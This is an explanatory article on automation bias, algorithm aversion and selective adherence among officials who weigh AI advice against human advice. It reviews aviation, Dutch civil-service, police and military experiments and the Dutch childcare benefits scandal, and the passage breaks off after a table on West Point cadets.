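# Cognitive biases in how public officials weigh AI advice against human advice

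## The biases and how experiments detect them

Public officials in many countries now make decisions with advice from computer systems. This advice, such as a risk score for a welfare claimant or a chatbot's policy memo, often comes alongside a caseworker's report or an analyst's opinion. Psychologists and scholars of public administration study how officials weigh the two kinds of advice and whether they make systematic mistakes. Some of these mistakes come from trusting machines too much or too little, while others would occur with any adviser.

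Suppose a benefits officer has to decide whether to open a fraud investigation into a household. A risk model has scored the household 9 out of 10, and the software recommends an investigation. But the file also holds a two-page assessment by an experienced investigator who visited the family last month. She concluded that the odd deposits in their bank account are a brother's repayments of a loan, attached the loan agreement, and advised closing the case.

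### Six ways to go wrong with one file

If he opens the investigation because of the score and never consults the loan agreement, he shows *automation bias*, which means relying on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. If the family is innocent, he has made a *commission error* by acting on the system's wrong advice. Suppose instead that the score had been 1, the software had raised no flag, and the investigator had found payslips from an undeclared job. An officer who closed that file because there was no flag would make an *omission error*, which means failing to act because the system gave no warning.

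When an official follows a machine's advice against an investigator's report, it matters whether he read the report. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call automation bias weak when a person never consults the contradicting evidence, and strong when the person knows about it and sides with the machine anyway. They treat the weak form as close to negligence. In the strong form, the official has handed over his judgment, and putting the report on top of the file would not help him.

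*Anchoring* is the tendency for the first number or judgment a person sees to pull their own estimate towards it. The officer might put the likelihood of fraud at 60 per cent if he sees the model's 9 first, but at 30 per cent if he starts with the investigator's report. This can happen even if he doesn't trust the model, and a colleague's 9 written on the folder could influence him just as much. Forecasting researchers measure this movement as the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the total distance between the two.

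*Over-reliance* means following advice when it is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants. *Under-reliance* means rejecting advice when it is right, or giving it too little weight. Neither term specifies a cause. An officer who rejects a model's correct score of 9 under-relies on the model whether he dislikes computers, likes the family or is tired.

*Algorithm aversion* means that an official under-relies on advice because it comes from a machine, and would have accepted the same advice from a senior investigator. Some researchers use the term more loosely, for any rejection of correct machine advice, and the difference is easy to miss when comparing results. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that a person can be free of both aversion and automation bias, so one is not simply the reverse of the other. Their example of the damage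 that rejection can do is the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. This was certainly under-reliance, but it may not have been aversion in the narrow sense, because a crew that expected an attack might have dismissed a human lookout as well.

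*Selective adherence* means following advice, whatever its source, mainly when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. An officer who believes that immigrants cheat accepts a high risk score for a family with a foreign surname but looks for reasons to doubt the same score for a family without one. In the first file he seems to show automation bias and in the second algorithm aversion, so the pattern is visible only across many files. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, derived the idea from studies of how officials read performance figures. They set it against the rival prediction of automation bias, that officials defer to the algorithm by default.

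### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the early evidence for automation bias comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared the errors of people who had a computer aid during a simulated flight task with those of people who did not. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half of them also had the aid, a scripted program with little resemblance to present-day AI, which monitored the gauges, announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but told them that the gauges were always right.

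Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to flag six of them, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unflagged events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Aided students followed the wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

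Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors. Blind faith is a poor explanation for their errors, because the students underrated the aid, guessing that it gave notice of about 81 per cent of events when it gave notice of 94 per cent. Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation that Aviation Today described in *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

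Although the students showed bias, they did better overall with the aid, a point that summaries of the experiment tend to omit. Skitka reports an average of 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it. By her figures, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. According to the 1999 abstract, students without the aid out-performed those who had it, but this was true only of the events where the aid failed.

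The participants could have made these errors by discounting the gauges or by not looking at them. In a follow-up, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and a set of gauges indicated fires in different engines, and told them how reliable each source was. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), the average choice was 0.01, so the students no longer preferred the computer overall. They mostly picked whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the flight-task errors came from a failure to check. That is plausible, but a written scenario removes the time pressure and supplies exact reliability figures, which an official with a full caseload seldom has.

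Later work extends the finding beyond students and cockpits. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not eliminate it. Complacency here means paying less attention to an automated task when other tasks compete for that attention. For current AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

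### Counting right and wrong advice

The flight experiment worked because the researchers knew which instructions were wrong. Anyone who knows which advice is wrong can sort an official's decisions into four cells. Here are invented counts for the benefits officer over 100 files, with a system that is right on 90 of them.

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer rejects the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
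| Advice is right | 81 | 9 (under-reliance) | 90 |
| Advice is wrong | 9 (over-reliance) | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

An officer's rate of agreement with an AI system does not show whether the officer defers to it too much or uses it well. Suppose the system is right on 90 of 100 files, and two officers each agree with it 90 times. One follows it on 88 of the 90 files where it is right and 2 of the 10 where it is wrong, so she decides 96 files correctly. The other follows it on 81 of the 90 and 9 of the 10, so he decides 82 correctly, fewer than the 90 he would have got right by following every recommendation without reading the files.

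Now suppose his supervisor warns him about automation bias and he grows suspicious. On the next 100 files he follows wrong advice 4 times instead of 9, but he also rejects right advice 27 times instead of 9. His correct decisions fall from 82 to 69, yet anyone who counted only over-reliance would conclude that the warning had cut the problem by more than half. Actual experiments run this risk. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and only 8 the matching measure of under-reliance, though 10 used a newer pair of measures meant to capture both.

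Those newer measures require the official to give his own opinion before he sees the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the word over-reliance only for cases in which a person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches. If the officer had already reached the wrong conclusion by himself on 5 of the 9 files in the lower left cell, the system misled him on 4 at most. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this set-up has a long history in research on human advice, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor framework. Because it makes people commit to an opinion first, it can understate anchoring. A real officer may see the score as soon as he opens the file and never form an independent view.

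Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, go a step further and count only the cases where person and system disagree at the outset, because in the others nobody can tell following from agreeing. They define the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

They then compare a person's γ with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how far to trust each source on each case. A γ above the ideal is over-reliance, and one below it is under-reliance. A person with the ideal γ can still do worse than the ideal decision-maker by following the system on the wrong cases. They call this discrimination loss. If the two officers above began with the same first opinions and sided with the system equally often, the gap of 14 correct decisions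 between them would be entirely discrimination loss. Telling the less accurate officer to trust the system more, or less, would not fix this.

This separation resolves an apparent contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier studies. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. But when researchers tally cases of right and wrong advice, they trace most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people follow the advice too much.

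Another objection to the table applies to any prediction about human behaviour. Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), imagine two loan applicants with identical files and identical AI advice, of whom one repays and one defaults. By the table, a banker who followed the advice both times relied well once and badly once, though nothing in the files distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy, and hold that a person should defer when the system can be expected to do better than the person would. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time and follows an adviser who is right 99.999 per cent of the time has made no error of reasoning when the adviser is wrong. One bad outcome after an official follows a score therefore proves little, and the table is informative only over many cases.

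### The same advice from a person

People move towards advice from almost anyone, so an experiment that compares officials who have an algorithm's recommendation with officials who have no advice cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of advice in general. Suppose a ministry randomly divides its officers into three groups and gives them all the same file. Without advice, 40 per cent open an investigation. With the algorithm's recommendation, 65 per cent do. In the third group, which reads the identical recommendation under an investigator's name, 63 per cent do. Advice in general therefore accounts for 23 points of the apparent 25-point effect of AI. The 2-point difference between the algorithm and the investigator could easily be chance.

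The flight experiment had no group with a human assistant. Its control students had no aid at all, so the gap between 41 and 3 per cent shows the effect of having a helper that usually calls out events. Skitka called automation bias "unique to automated decision making contexts", but a human assistant who called out the same events and missed the same six might have lulled the students just as well.

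Researchers who want to isolate the effect of advice coming from an algorithm now compare it with human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's automation bias hypothesis was that decision-makers follow algorithmic advice more than human advice when similar evidence contradicts both. Kahn and colleagues asked participants to identify a military target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them revise their answer. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion, as people being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human.

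A difference between the groups is not in itself an error, because officers should follow the model more if they have good grounds to think it predicts fraud better than investigators do.

### When deference is a mistake

A researcher can call deference an error only if there is a known right answer or evidence that should have made the official doubt the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues include contradicting evidence in their definition of automation bias. A pilot who obeys a navigation instruction may exhibit the bias if the flight instruments plainly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction, even if he ends up off course in both cases. They also exclude errors caused by an impossible workload. An officer with thirty seconds per file may approve every score because his office has left him no other way to work.

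In a target-identification task, the experimenter chooses the target, so the right answer can be known. In fraud cases it usually can't, because if the officer closes the file, nobody investigates the family. Experiments on such decisions have to rely on a conflicting document, such as the investigator's report, which is weaker evidence than a known answer because the investigator may be wrong. Researchers can still compare responses to human and algorithmic advice, because the conflict is the same in both groups. The overall level of deference is much harder to interpret. If 60 per cent of officers follow the score over the report, that might be far too many or about right.

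Who takes part matters too. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and about half of the studies acknowledged the limits of using laypeople on tasks outside their expertise. Unlike a crowd worker, a benefits officer who follows a wrong score may have to defend the decision to the family, and perhaps to a court.

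## Dutch civil servants and police officers: following advice that fits what they already believe

Two teams ran experiments on public officials in the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 civil servants, after giving members of the public much the same task. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), tested 124 police officers. Neither team found that officials defer to an algorithm by default. Both found some sign that people accept advice more readily when it fits what they already think, although Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found it among members of the public but not among the civil servants.

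### The school-board task

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked each participant to imagine sitting on a school's board and choosing which teacher's contract not to renew. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance, scored from 1 to 10, and a written assessment from the school's own personnel staff. The two conflicted, so anyone who relied on the assessment would not pick the teacher with the lowest score. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and told the others that human consultants had. Participants read that the predictions were 95 per cent accurate. Those who chose the teacher with the lowest score counted as following the advice.

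| Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the human consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

A bias towards machines would produce higher figures in the algorithm's column. Instead, the public followed the algorithm and the consultants almost equally often, and the civil servants followed the algorithm only about half as often as the consultants. The gap among civil servants is probably not due to chance. With groups of equal size, about 32 civil servants followed the algorithm and 58 followed the consultants, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide in roughly one experiment in 200. These officials therefore showed some algorithm aversion in the narrow sense, although more than nine in ten rejected the advice whether it came from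 the algorithm or the consultants.

Among the public, the results rule out a large preference for the algorithm but not a modest one. Again assuming equal groups, studies 1 and 2 together are compatible with an advantage for the algorithm of up to about 4 percentage points. A difference of that size may be more important than it looks, because the personnel assessment had already persuaded nine people in ten, leaving few who might go either way. A rise from 10.5 to 14.3 per cent increases the odds of following the advice by about 40 per cent. On a more evenly balanced file, where half of all officials would follow a human adviser, the same increase in odds would mean that 59 per cent would follow the algorithm.

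So many people rejecting advice that they had just read was 95 per cent accurate is also odd. Suppose a board member takes the figure literally, has no prior view of the teachers, and thinks that personnel assessments are right 80 per cent of the time. The score then gives odds of 19 to 1 that the low-scoring teacher is the right choice, and the assessment gives odds of 4 to 1 against. If the two sources make mistakes independently, the combined odds are 19 to 4 in favour of following the score, a probability of about 83 per cent. By this calculation, the usual error in all three studies was relying too little on the advice, and members of the public made it equally with the algorithm and the consultants. In Kahn and colleagues' American experiment on identifying military targets, participants also rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

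The participants may have had good reasons for their choices, though. It isn't clear what 95 per cent accuracy means for a score out of 10. It could mean ranking teachers correctly or scoring them within a point of the truth. A board that lets a teacher go also has to give her a reason, and it can find one in a written assessment but not in a score of 4 out of 10. Since the teachers were invented, nobody can check which choice was right.

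### The name on the low score

In study 2, and again with the civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied whether the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch name or a name associated with an ethnic minority that many Dutch people stereotype negatively. If people follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype, they should act on the low score more often when it belongs to the minority teacher.

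In study 2, participants followed the advice more often when the teacher had the minority name (12.3 per cent) than when the teacher had the Dutch name (8.6 per cent). This made the minority teacher over 40 per cent more likely to lose the job on the same score. The difference in numbers of people is small, about 56 participants against 39 if the two groups were the same size.

Whether the gap is statistically significant depends on the test. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc used a one-sided test, which measures how often chance would produce a gap this large in the predicted direction. Assuming an even split between the groups, that probability is between 3 and 4 per cent, below the conventional threshold of 5. A two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction, gives about 7 per cent, above the threshold. A one-sided test is legitimate when researchers have committed to a direction beforehand,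 but it lets them conclude little if the result goes the other way. This happened with the civil servants, who were less likely to follow a low score when the teacher had the minority name.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether algorithms make selective adherence worse. They might, because a person who would be ashamed to act on a stereotype might feel free to do so when a computer's number supports it. The study found no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice, but it had almost no chance of finding one. It divided 904 people into four groups of about 226 and compared the effect of the name when the advice came from the algorithm with its effect when the advice came from the consultants. The difference between those effects would have had to be about 11 percentage points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A difference that large was close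 to impossible, because only about one participant in ten followed any advice at all. The result is best read as no information on whether people act on prejudice more readily when the advice comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert.

It is also unclear what the name changed. Participants may have taken the low score more seriously when it fitted a stereotype, which is selective adherence, or they may have been readier to dismiss the minority teacher whatever the score was, which is ordinary discrimination. Either would produce the difference between 12.3 and 8.6 per cent. To separate them, researchers would have to give another group the same files without scores and see whom they chose to dismiss.

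The two explanations have the same consequence for a government that buys a scoring system to make its decisions fairer. Suppose a school system scores 1,000 minority teachers and 1,000 others, and the model is unbiased, with 100 low scores in each group. At the rates in study 2, about 12 minority teachers and about 9 others lose their contracts. Now suppose the model is biased and gives low scores to 200 of the minority teachers. About 25 of them lose their contracts, against 9 of the others. Minority teachers get twice as many low scores but lose nearly three times as many contracts, because the people reviewing the scores add their own bias. Research has similarly found that judges use the same risk scores differently for Black and white defendants.

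### The childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' behaviour to the timing of study 3, which they ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) had brought down the government.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. By estimates at the time, it wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters over more than a decade, often because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. It then demanded the whole allowance back, which for many families came to tens of thousands of euros. Parents fell into debt, and some lost their jobs or their homes.

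From 2013 the authority selected applications for checking with a risk model whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but, according to Amnesty International, were not told why the model had scored them highly. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the tax authority's handling of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary committee reported that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

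Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an illustration of their theory, since the model directed suspicion at people whom some officials already suspected. The theory partly fits, but much of the damage had other causes, which can be explained without any bias in how officials weigh advice. The tax authority read the law as requiring full repayment even for trivial errors, the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019, and politicians had demanded a crackdown after an earlier fraud case involving Bulgarian migrants. Officials who saw a high score without any reasons also had little basis for weighing it.

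The figures give some support to the scandal as an explanation of study 3. Civil servants followed the human consultants nearly as often as the public had in study 2, at 8.6 per cent against 9.5, but followed the algorithm much less, at 4.8 per cent against 10.8. If civil servants were just more careful than the public, both rates should have fallen. News about a discriminatory government algorithm should mainly lower the rate for algorithms, as happened here. There is also independent evidence that attitudes to AI affect behaviour. In the annotation experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct its mistakes, so a scandal that lowered officials' opinion of algorithms could well have made them quicker to reject an algorithm's advice.

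Study 3 is hard to compare with study 2 because both the participants and the timing were different. Civil servants may have distrusted government software long before 2021 because they had to use it. They also know the rules on equal treatment, and some may have guessed that a survey about dismissing a teacher with a minority name was a test of prejudice. A survey of civil servants from before the scandal would help separate the effect of the timing from that of the participants, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had none.

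Civil servants who were unfamiliar with the government's use of algorithms offer a weak test of whether the scandal changed behaviour by teaching officials about biased algorithms. If it did, this subgroup should have learned less from it and behaved more like the public in study 2. But an official could know nothing about risk models and still know that the tax authority had targeted parents with foreign backgrounds, which newspapers had reported for years. Too few officials followed the advice, as well. Only about 90 of the 1,345 did, so a subgroup with a quarter of the civil servants would include about 22 of them, spread over four combinations of adviser and name.

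The scandal is therefore a plausible but untested explanation. If it is correct, study 3 describes Dutch officials when they were unusually wary, and they may have become less wary since.

### Police officers and predicted escape routes

Selten and colleagues gave officers a task closer to their own work. Their online survey ran in May and early June 2021, a few months after the cabinet resigned, so any wariness from the scandal may have affected these officers too. Each officer read up to three scenarios in which a dispatcher asked for help sealing off the area after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two locations on a map. The officer then chose where to go.

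The researchers had already interviewed police officers to learn which location an experienced officer would prefer. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by motorway in fast cars. The location near the motorway therefore matched professional judgment, and the other contradicted it. The researchers randomly varied which of the two the system recommended and whether it gave a reason. One reason given for the location away from the motorway was that officers there could stop the suspects from fleeing into the neighbouring town.

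About 400 officers received the survey, and 124 completed at least one scenario, completing 294 in all. They rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7 by answering questions such as whether the AI had used the right information and given a correct recommendation. The average scores were as follows.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice contradicts professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
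| Advice matches professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already believed, by an estimated 0.38 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations added an estimated 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the interval reaches 0.40, so the data do not rule out an effect as large as that of matching advice. Selten and colleagues' claim that prior knowledge is far more important than explanation is stronger than these overlapping intervals support. In other experiments, explanations have sometimes made people accept wrong advice.

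They also write that officers "only trust" recommendations that confirm what they already thought, but the table shows a much milder effect. Officers trusted contradicting advice somewhat less than matching advice, yet still rated it almost 4.9 out of 7 on average, well above the midpoint of the scale.

Part of the difference may come from differences between the officers in each group. Among officers who received no explanation, those who got matching advice also reported more trust in technology generally, by up to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Selten and colleagues doubt that this had a substantial effect, and suggest that the advice itself may have raised officers' general trust. But 0.6 points is larger than the effect they report, and the gap between matching and contradicting advice is about twice as wide in the groups without explanations (0.53 points) as in the groups with them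 (0.27).

Officials may also trust advice without following it. The abstract states that officers "trust and follow" advice that matches their judgment, but the main text gives no rates of following for matching and contradicting advice. It reports only that the odds of following a recommendation were about 28 per cent higher for each extra point of trust. On that estimate, a gain of 0.38 points would move an officer from following half of all recommendations to following about 52 per cent. The actual difference in following between matching and contradicting advice could be far larger, because an officer who would have driven to the motorway anyway will go there when the system recommends it, without having been influenced by the advice. The researchers also surveyed a group that received no AI recommendation, which would show where officers go unaided, but they left it out of their analysis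 because it did not test any of their registered hypotheses.

The experiment shows something about how officers treat advice they disagree with, but it cannot show whether they treat advice from a machine differently, because no officer received the recommendation from a person. An officer who expects the robbers to take the motorway might doubt an experienced colleague who sends him to a side road just as much as he doubts the system.

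### When favouring agreeable advice is reasonable

Selten and colleagues interpret the trust scores as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that supports one's existing view and discount the rest. But an unbiased officer would also trust matching advice more. Suppose his own judgment picks the right location 70 per cent of the time, the system picks it 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The system's recommendation is then 90 per cent likely to be right when it matches his judgment and 63 per cent likely when it doesn't. He should report more trust in the first case because a second, independent judgment supports the recommendation.

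Whether an officer should follow a system that disagrees with him depends on how often his own judgment is right. The officer in this example should still follow it, because when they disagree the system has a 63 per cent chance of being right and he has a 37 per cent chance. If his own judgment were right 85 per cent of the time, a contradicting recommendation would have only a 41 per cent chance of being right, and he should ignore it. An officer shows bias when he ignores contradicting advice more often than these probabilities justify. Nobody can tell whether the Dutch officers did this, because the robbers were fictional and neither location was correct.

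The teacher-name test gives a much clearer example of bias. Participants saw the same score and the same personnel assessment, and a teacher's ethnic background is no evidence of how well she teaches. Following her low score more readily because of her name is therefore a mistake, however accurate the score is. The statistical evidence for this effect is weaker than in the police experiment, but the police result might reflect good reasoning.

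The same distinction affects how well officials can check AI systems. Selten and colleagues point out that officers who weigh advice against experience will catch some of a system's errors, but not those that agree with their own prejudices. They add that if engineers removed a bias from a system, officers who still held that bias would be hard to persuade to follow its advice. Both points are sound if the officers' judgment is prejudiced, but if it is well founded, their resistance makes human review worthwhile.

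### Why a written scenario may hide automation bias

Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias appears less prominent in frontline government work than in other automated fields. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of it, but they warn that it may grow as officials become used to AI. Their caution is justified because written scenarios leave out most of what seems to cause the bias.

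In the school-board task, the personnel assessment appeared alongside the score, so participants didn't have to open another file, telephone anyone or notice that something was missing. This design can detect the strong form of automation bias but gives little opportunity for the weak form, in which a person never looks at the contrary evidence. In Skitka's work, automation bias appeared in the simulated flight but not in the written scenario, so running only the written version would have missed it.

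The participants had no history with the system either. The police officers encountered theirs three times at most and never learned whether it had been right. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias occurs mainly in fields with a long record of highly reliable systems. Reading that a system is 95 per cent accurate probably doesn't have the same effect as using it. A benefits officer who has checked 200 scores and found 190 correct has learned that checking is usually a waste of time, and is likely to check the next one less carefully.

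The survey also left out workload. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on American child protection, argues that officials under time pressure default to the algorithm's recommendation and turn from analysing cases to verifying outputs and handling exceptions. It uses national records from 2010 to 2023 to compare agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share in which the agency confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper interprets this as a sign that agencies had lost some of their capacity to judge cases. The evidence is indirect, because the records do not show whether a particular official read a report or relied on its score, and the share could also have fallen because the algorithm changed which families were investigated. Still, a survey without a time limit would not detect this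 kind of loss.

Organisations also differ in how much room they give officials to disagree. Selten and colleagues cite a comparison of predictive policing in which Dutch police treated their system as a "helping hand", while German officers could less easily depart from theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. Having to justify a decision could lead an official to study the file more closely, or to follow the score because a mistake is easier to defend if the system recommended it.

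The Dutch experiments therefore support only the claim that people who have contradicting evidence in front of them, and time to read it, do not give an algorithm's prediction more weight than the same prediction from human experts. They provide little evidence about how an official would treat the advice when working on the fortieth file of the day with a system that has been right all week.

### Officials in other countries

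Researchers studying officials elsewhere have mostly examined related questions instead of repeating the Dutch tasks. In *Unveiling civil servants' preferences*, Li, Sun and Xi (2025) report a survey experiment on what makes Chinese civil servants willing to adopt algorithmic decision-making. Regulation of the algorithm and the match between human and machine each affected their willingness, partly by changing trust. This suggests that officials' attitudes depend on the conditions of use as well as on any fixed liking or dislike of machines. But a civil servant who welcomes an algorithm may still check its output carefully, so the result cannot show whether Chinese officials would follow a wrong score.

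Körtner and Arni (2024), in *Algorithmic Predictions and Bureaucratic Behavior Adjustment*, gave caseworkers at an employment service access to algorithmic predictions during their normal work. This field intervention involved the real clients and working conditions that the Dutch survey scenarios lacked, but it gave the researchers less control over the evidence. Everyone in the school-board task read the same assessment, while a caseworker may reject a prediction because of something a job seeker said in conversation that isn't in any record.

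Interviews can reveal some of those reasons. Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, asked frontline officials how they used algorithmic tools. Most combined the tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deference was rare. Selten and colleagues cite these interviews as consistent with their own results. But officials may describe their own deference inaccurately, as the pilots in the engine-fire simulation did.

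*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view of a family, they tended to explain the difference away. The Dutch police officers responded similarly to advice that contradicted their experience, but the caseworkers were deciding about real families.

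Even so, the transcripts do not show whether the workers were biased. Ignoring a middling score may be sensible because it carries little information. Discounting a high score may also be sensible if the worker knows, for instance, that it reflects old reports about a relative who has since moved out. But discounting it is a mistake if she would have accepted the same score for a family she already distrusted. To test for bias, researchers would have to compare how workers treat equal scores for families they view differently, and then follow what happened to the children.

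## Military cadets and the public: identifying aircraft with an AI or a human analyst

The Dutch scenarios had no right answer, and the police officers never received the same recommendation from a person. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) addressed both limitations with a military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each plane belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. Participants could change their answer after hearing from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to cadets at West Point, where the US Army educates future officers.

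### Ten aircraft and an unreliable adviser

Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit, and found out at once whether each answer was right. They then completed ten timed rounds. In the five easier rounds, they had 10 seconds and could see enough of the plane to identify it. In the five harder rounds, they had 7 seconds and could not see one of the features at all.

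After giving a first answer, participants in most rounds read an adviser's verdict. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training. The messages were otherwise identical. Participants then saw their first answer again and chose whether to keep it. In about one round in nine, they instead read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

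The researchers also decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was right only about half the time. The thoroughly tested adviser was no more accurate than the one still in testing. Participants did not know this and could judge the adviser only by the description they were given.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's main result relates people's background in AI to how often they changed their answer after advice from the AI. They scored each participant's background from 0 to 1, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest score switch in 20 per cent of rounds, those with a moderate score in 25 per cent, and those with the highest score in 16 per cent. They conclude that people who know nothing about AI are somewhat averse to it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people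 who know a lot come closest to the right balance. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their competence.

The evidence for the fall at high scores is weaker than the evidence for the rise. The curve peaks at a score of about 0.42 under the published coefficients, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16 per cent figure also appears to be the prediction for a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. The prediction for the highest score in the summary statistics, 0.86, is about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted averages also rise and then fall, so the general shape may well be right. But only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly, so the experiment is poor evidence about experts.

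It is also unclear whether people who switched more were relying on the AI too much. In practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 planes out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing should accept any advice they believe is better than a coin toss. Their guess would differ from the advice about half the time, so they would switch in about 50 per cent of rounds. Participants switched in 23 per cent. Given what they had read about a well-tested adviser, many of them may have used the advice too little, although the adviser's real accuracy made the advice worthless.

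Horowitz and Kahn estimated the curve only for advice from the AI. People with a moderate background in AI may be more open to advice from any source, in which case advice from a human analyst would have produced the same curve.

An appendix contains better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. For participants who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches from a wrong answer to a right one with switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Corrections made up about half of these switches among people with little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. Those with the most background were thus better at choosing which advice to follow, a difference that the overall switching rate would not show. But the experiment did not assign anyone to learn about AI, and people who know more about it may also be better at recognising shapes.

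Participants switched most often for the human analyst when advisers were described as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when advisers were described as still in testing. The most skilled participants, who had identified all five practice planes, switched about 24 per cent of the time for a well-tested human, 20 per cent for a well-tested AI and 16 per cent for an AI still in testing. They seem to have held the AI to a slightly higher standard.

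### How often cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets in May 2025, about 45 per cent of those they invited from a compulsory course in international relations. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They measured errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the picture.

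| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, in wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

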